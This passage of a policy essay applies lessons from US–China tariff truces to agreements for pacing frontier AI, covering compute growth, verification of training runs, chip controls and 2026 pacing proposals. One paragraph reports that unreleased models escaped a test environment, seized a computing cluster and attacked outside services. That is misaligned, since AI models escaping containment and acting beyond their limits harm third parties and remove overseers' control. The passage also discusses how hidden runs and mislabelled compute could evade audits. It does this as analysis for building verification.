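| Phase One, 2020 | None for the tariff cuts | No | US: promised purchases. China: a lower tariff on some goods | No new rounds for over four years |
| Geneva, 2025 | 90 days, extended | No | Both: an end to three-digit tariffs | Quarrel within three weeks, then a repair |
| Busan, 2025 | One year, extended by two months | Yes | US: rare earths and soybeans. China: lower tariffs and no Affiliates Rule | Still in force after 13 months |

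Every pause offered a way out of the escalation because it gave each government something to present as a gain. But each government could also describe the deal in its own way, so the two sides sometimes disagreed later about what they had promised, as they did after Osaka.

Four of the six pauses had short terms. A government that only suspends a tariff keeps its leverage and can tell critics at home that it has given nothing away for good. A meeting between leaders gives officials a deadline for finishing the bargaining and lets a leader claim credit for a retreat. The Busan pause had both features, but so did the Buenos Aires pause, which failed. Phase One had neither and lasted longest. These features seem to make a pause easier to start, but they are less reliable at keeping it going.

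The Busan truce may have held because each country had just seen how much the other could hurt it. But the two sides had also planned four leaders' meetings for 2026 and matched each other's suspensions, and in February a Supreme Court ruling took away Washington's fastest tariff threat. Any of these could explain why neither side broke the truce, and we can't tell which mattered because no other case has some of them without the rest.

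Seven cases are too few to separate that many causes. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and the five US–China cases are not independent, because officials in both countries had learned from the earlier rounds. The effect of the 1934 agreements is also hard to isolate, because the war that followed strengthened American exporters too. The cases are more useful for ruling out simple rules. Buenos Aires shows that a deadline, a summit and gains for both sides do not guarantee a lasting pause, and Phase One shows that a pause can last for years after one side misses its main promise.

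## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI and compute

The findings from tariff disputes may not all hold for frontier AI. Tariffs apply to goods that customs officers count at the border, while an AI deal would have to cover chips, training runs and research methods. Chips stay in the buyer's hands after a truce ends, companies can hide a training run, and a country that breaks a deal may gain a permanent lead. These differences should make AI deals harder to keep. However, an uncontrolled race could harm both countries and only a few firms work at the frontier, which may make deals easier to keep.

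### What stays behind after a truce

When a tariff truce ends, both governments can restore their tariffs and return roughly to where they started. Washington could cancel its H200 export licences, but it could not recover the chips already in China.

The amount left behind depends on how fast compute is growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so over t months it grows by a factor of about 2^(t/9).

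| Length of truce | Tariff truce of that length | Growth in quarterly chip sales | Share of all compute that arrived during the truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 days | Osaka, 2019 | 1.09-fold | 8% |
| 90 days | Geneva, 2025 | 1.26-fold | 20% |
| 1 year | Busan, as first agreed | 2.5-fold | 60% |
| 14 months | Busan, with its extension | 2.9-fold | 66% |

The last column assumes that sales have always grown at this rate and that all the chips still work. American imports, by contrast, barely changed as a share of GDP during the trade war, so after a year's truce the two sides were bargaining over much the same trade as before. Existing institutions are also too slow for compute. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which governments coordinate export controls, takes three years on average to produce a new or revised control, according to CSIS. Quarterly chip sales would grow 16-fold in that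 time.

A deal on compute therefore needs different terms from a tariff truce. Under a cap set at today's number of chips, the countries would be giving up much more after a year than on the day they signed. A ratio between the two countries' compute, such as the 10 to 1 that Moolenaar wants to preserve, would take longer to become outdated. If a deal paused training but let chip deliveries continue, both countries could start much larger training runs when it ended and make up some of the lost time.

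Research methods are even harder to take back. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that American chip controls pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, and cites DeepSeek's R1 model as a result. Those researchers would keep what they learned even if the United States lifted the controls.

Some AI concessions can still be reversed. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a government that stops sales regains some leverage. Rented compute is easier to withdraw, more like a suspended tariff, because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia loses them when the rental ends. If Washington ever offers compute in exchange for restraint, allowing rentals would be safer than allowing chip sales, although the company would keep any model it had trained.

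### Finding a hidden training run

Governments publish their tariffs because importers have to pay them, so the other side can respond the same day. A training run happens inside a building, so outsiders may not learn of it for months. In the tariff game, a delay of k periods before punishment tightens the condition for cooperation to d^k ≥ 1/2. If a period is three months and inspectors need a year to find a forbidden run, k is 4 and d must be at least 0.84, so the government must value what happens a year from now at least half as much as what happens today. Most governments would meet that condition in a trade dispute, but one that expects the next year to decide who leads in AI might not.

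Outside analysts can find large data centres and estimate their power, as Cottier and Bye did for Huawei's site at Horinger. They are much worse at counting all the chips in a country. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for China is more than two and a half times its lowest, and Nvidia at first could not find many of Megaspeed's chips.

The hardest thing to verify is what a working data centre is computing. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for this are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Outsiders can check a shutdown fairly easily, since a running data centre draws power and gives off heat. But a shutdown would cut off everyone who uses AI services, so few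 governments would agree to it except in an emergency. Better tools would make a treaty less disruptive, because data centres could keep running while inspectors confirmed that nobody was training a forbidden model.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method for verifying a slowdown that would not need new chips. Each AI company would log every computing job with its chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data, sort the jobs into research on new capabilities and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version is not robust enough, because companies under pressure would find ways to mislabel work. They think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. If that is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still misreport the use of 60,000. Such an audit could show that a company had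 greatly reduced its research, but it could not rule out one hidden run.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, describes three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity. The work is at an early stage, as shown by the think tank IFP's August 2026 recommendation that the US government set up a verification consortium with industry, build test sites and construct one fully verifiable data centre.

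Riezman's tariff model also suggests choosing the indicator carefully. Compute is closer than model quality to the conduct that a deal would limit, although model quality is easy to test. A Chinese model can improve through distillation or a better training method without any forbidden run, so penalties based on model quality would sometimes fall on a government that had kept its word.

### When a breach wins a lasting lead

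A country that breaks a tariff agreement gains only until its partners retaliate. A country that breaks an AI agreement might use its head start to build systems that widen its lead, so retaliation could come too late to matter.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the tariff game, with slowing down in place of open trade and racing in place of a tariff. Let q be the probability that punishment fails. If punishment works, the offender gets 2 in every later period, and if it fails, the offender goes on getting 4. Breaking the deal is then worth

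4 + (2 + 2q) × d/(1 − d)

Keeping it is still worth 3/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good when

d ≥ 1/(2(1 − q))

If q is 0, the threshold for d is 1/2, as before. If q is 1/4, the threshold is 0.67. Once q reaches 1/2, d would have to be 1 or more, so no threat can hold the deal together, however patient the governments are. Slow detection raises the threshold further, because d^k replaces d. With a year's delay, increasing q from 0 to 1/4 raises the threshold for each three-month period from 0.84 to 0.90.

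The main reason to expect a high q is recursive self-improvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI cannot yet develop its own successor without human help and may never do so, but Anthropic's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–25. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

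Others doubt that a lead would last. IFP also notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026, and that a shortage of data could limit progress even if AI did all the research. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. So far, Chinese developers have stayed within about nine months of American ones with roughly a tenth of the compute, which suggests a low q. But most of that record predates heavily automated research, so it is weak evidence about what happens next.

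The two countries probably face different values of q. The United States has far more compute, so a secret American run is more likely to win a lasting lead than a secret Chinese one. If q is 0.4 for an American breach and 0.1 for a Chinese one, the thresholds are 0.83 and 0.56. China would then have more reason to worry about cheating than the United States would, although American debate usually assumes the opposite.

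### A danger both countries share

A tariff war makes both countries poorer, but they can live with it for years. An AI race might do far worse damage. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment together, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that a more capable group of models could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6–12 months.

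If mutual racing pays each side 0 instead of 2, breaking the deal is worth 4 once and nothing afterwards. Slowing down together is better when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 4, so the threshold falls to 1/4. Shared danger also leaves more room for punishment to fail:

| Chance that punishment fails | Threshold for d if mutual racing pays 2 | Threshold if it pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
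| 40% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 50% | No deal holds | 0.50 |
| 70% | No deal holds | 0.83 |

These figures assume that governments carry out the punishment, but shared danger makes that less likely. When the rival races, a government now gets 1 by staying slow and 0 by racing as well. Racing in return would hurt the government itself, so the rival may not believe the threat. A threat to punish a forbidden training run with tariffs, or by withholding chips or rare earths, would be easier to believe, because these measures cost the government something but do not add to the danger.

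The effect also depends on whether both governments accept that the danger is real. Beall (2025) told a House committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that a deal might be possible with appropriate verification. Brundage and Werner likewise think that the two countries share an interest in survival but that they disagree about relative power, where most of the everyday competition takes place. But in June 2026 Feith told a Senate committee that the United States must win the race. If only one government believes in the danger, the other does not have the lower threshold.

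Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, reject the race comparison and instead compare AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. Nobody gains by leaving a stag hunt that the others have joined, so the difficulty is trusting the others to take part. The present game would become a stag hunt if the payoff from racing alone were 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an accident could harm the leader too, and the payoff from mutual racing were still 2. Each government would then do better to slow down if it thought the other at least two-thirds likely to do so. A deal to slow down would need reassurance more than threats, which could even harm it by making each side expect the other to race.

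The argument that AI competition is a stag hunt rests on the fact that one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it. This is especially true of open models, but only one country can be ahead. The stag hunt therefore fits accident prevention better than military competition.

### About two dozen laboratories

Tariffs on China leaked partly because so many firms could reroute their goods. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay by Charlie Andrade, argues that AI rules could hold where tariffs did not. It compares the roughly 50,000 exporters who faced the trade war with the perhaps two dozen organisations that hold both countries' frontier chips and models, few enough for governments to summon their chief executives by name. If engineers from both countries agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, firms could not avoid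 the test by rerouting through a third country such as Vietnam.

The comparison with trade is useful, but it mixes up laboratories and chips. Few firms train frontier models, while chips pass through many dealers and data centres, as the Megaspeed case shows. People would evade a rule that depended on knowing where the chips are, much as they evaded the tariffs. Because there are so few laboratories, one that ignores a limit can set the frontier for everybody, whereas one exporter who evades a tariff barely affects trade.

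The China Focus essay predicts that the opportunity will close as Chinese companies sell access to their models abroad and developers release open-weight models, which anyone can run privately. It also reports that the Pentagon banned Anthropic's Claude after the company demanded guarantees about military use, so even a government and its country's leading laboratories can disagree sharply.

A small group is easier to organise, but it may write the rules in its own favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be trusted to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Exporters defended the American tariff agreements of 1934, but an AI slowdown has no such defenders by default, since each company could hope to gain by ending it.

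The design of a slowdown could change that. In an example by Dean and Larsen, a company spends 66% of its compute on research into new capabilities without a slowdown. With one, it spends 20% on that research and 51% on serving customers. Companies would earn money from the compute they took out of research, and their customers would get better service. IFP proposes a similar shift towards applications and safety research if automated AI research crosses an agreed risk threshold. The extra revenue would give some companies a reason to defend the arrangement, though it is uncertain whether it would outweigh the hope of overtaking a competitor.

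### Chip controls as leverage for a slowdown

People who want the United States and China to slow down together disagree about what to do with American chip controls in the meantime. Some think the controls create the leverage for a deal, because China has no reason to accept limits on a race it might win. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. IFP also wants tighter chip controls to give the United States more time and leverage.

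In the game, leverage makes the weaker side more willing to deal and the stronger side less willing. Suppose the controls cut China's payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1. Punishment would then cost China 2 in each period instead of 1, so its threshold for d falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and China becomes easier to hold to a deal. But the controls probably also raise the American payoff from racing. If that payoff is 2.5, the American threshold rises to 2/3. If it reaches 3, Washington does as well by racing as by keeping the deal, so the threat of a return to racing no longer deters it from breaking its promise. This is Johnson's exception for tariff wars, in which a much larger country may prefer the war to free trade.

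Export controls give Washington leverage in a negotiation only if it would relax them, or refrain from tightening them, in return for restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". China has already rejected that combination. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while also trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. These public statements in state media may be harsher than what Chinese officials would say in private.

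CSIS makes the opposing argument that bargaining with the controls destroys their credibility. Allies, for example, fear that they will be left enforcing a rule the United States has dropped. The H20 and Affiliates Rule cases support this argument. But in those cases Washington exchanged controls for minerals and a calmer trade relationship, which is different from exchanging them for a verified limit on AI training. CSIS itself says that governments used to adjust export controls when an adversary's behaviour changed. Relaxing chip controls because inspectors had confirmed a Chinese limit would fit that older practice, provided officials stated the condition from the start.

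Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 also suggests that this leverage is shrinking, since an offer to sell chips matters less to a government that no longer wants to depend on them. The United States has other sources of leverage, including its market, but China trusts it very little. CSIS recommends talks on the export controls themselves, covering how governments add goods or companies to their lists and how far their rules reach abroad. Such talks might build more trust than another exchange of suspended measures.

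### Which tariff findings apply to AI

| Finding from the tariff cases | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and assurances that cost nothing are a poor guide to what a government will do | Yes | Governments have the same reasons to exaggerate about AI |
| Governments wait for others to go first | Yes | A company that slows alone loses customers, and its country loses part of its lead |
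| Substitution outlasts the restriction | Yes | China has already continued replacing American chips and software after Washington relaxed its rules |
| Separate accounts of one deal lead to quarrels | Yes | The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no common text |
| Simultaneous, reversible steps hold well for short periods | With changes | They suit rented compute and waiting periods, but nobody can take back delivered chips |
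| A one-year truce gives time to negotiate | With changes | Compute grows so fast that limits need to be ratios, or terms shorter |
| Quick retaliation deters | With changes | Retaliation can start only after somebody finds the breach |
| Agreements last when firms profit from them | With changes | AI companies profit only if the deal moves compute to paying customers |
| Retaliation can restore the balance after a breach | No, if a lead can last | An offender that has pulled far ahead may no longer care about punishment |
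| A large country can gain by pushing down foreign prices | No | A ban on chip sales brings in no tax and costs American firms revenue |

Leaders may find it easier to back down in AI competition than in a trade war. A leader who withdraws a tariff threat looks weak to voters who were told to expect the tariff, while slowing AI is popular. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But the pollsters did not ask the harder question of whether Americans would still want to slow down if China did not.

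### The pacing proposals of 2026

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable models improve. The letter says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

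The governments that ratified the 1930 tariff truce faced the same problem, since none would start without the others. The letter avoids their mistake by asking for tools before commitments. As a signal, it resembles the 1929 tariff protests, because signing it obliges no company to act. It may still have some effect if the situation is better described as a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary.

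Amodei's September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for a later agreement, because they could notice a breach inside a company within days or weeks. But they would reassure China only if it trusted them or had its own, and the United States would likewise need to trust the evaluators in Chinese companies or have its own there.

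In November, Amodei proposed legislation with a "speed limit" that would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026).

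In Fearon's terms, the six-week delay is a sunk cost, since the company gives up that time whatever its competitors do. The company gives up much less with the 14-day wait, and most of the low-cost signals in Quek's experiments did not improve credibility. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The result depends on one forecasting model, but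 the reason for the short delays is simple and probably holds in others.

A waiting period shares some features that helped the Busan suspensions hold. Two governments could start it on the same day, it would burden both about equally, and either could drop it at once if the other cheated. However, outsiders can see whether a tariff is suspended but not which model a company's researchers are using. Dean and Larsen suggest that their logs and audits could verify such waits, so that method would have to be introduced before the waiting period or alongside it.

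A wait that applied only to American companies would repeat the problem of the Ouchy Convention, in which Britain expected to benefit from other countries' tariff cuts without making its own. If American developers lost 126 days and Chinese developers lost none, a nine-month American lead would shrink by almost half. It might shrink less, because Chinese developers who train on the answers of American models would also have to wait for those models. Even so, Congress is unlikely to keep such a rule for long if China benefits without imposing a similar wait.

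IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. Judging by the tariff record, joint work on verification would be a better start than an immediate limit on training, because neither side would have to go first or give up compute. The two governments could then try matched waiting periods of a few months at a time. Nothing either government has published about the dialogue goes that far.
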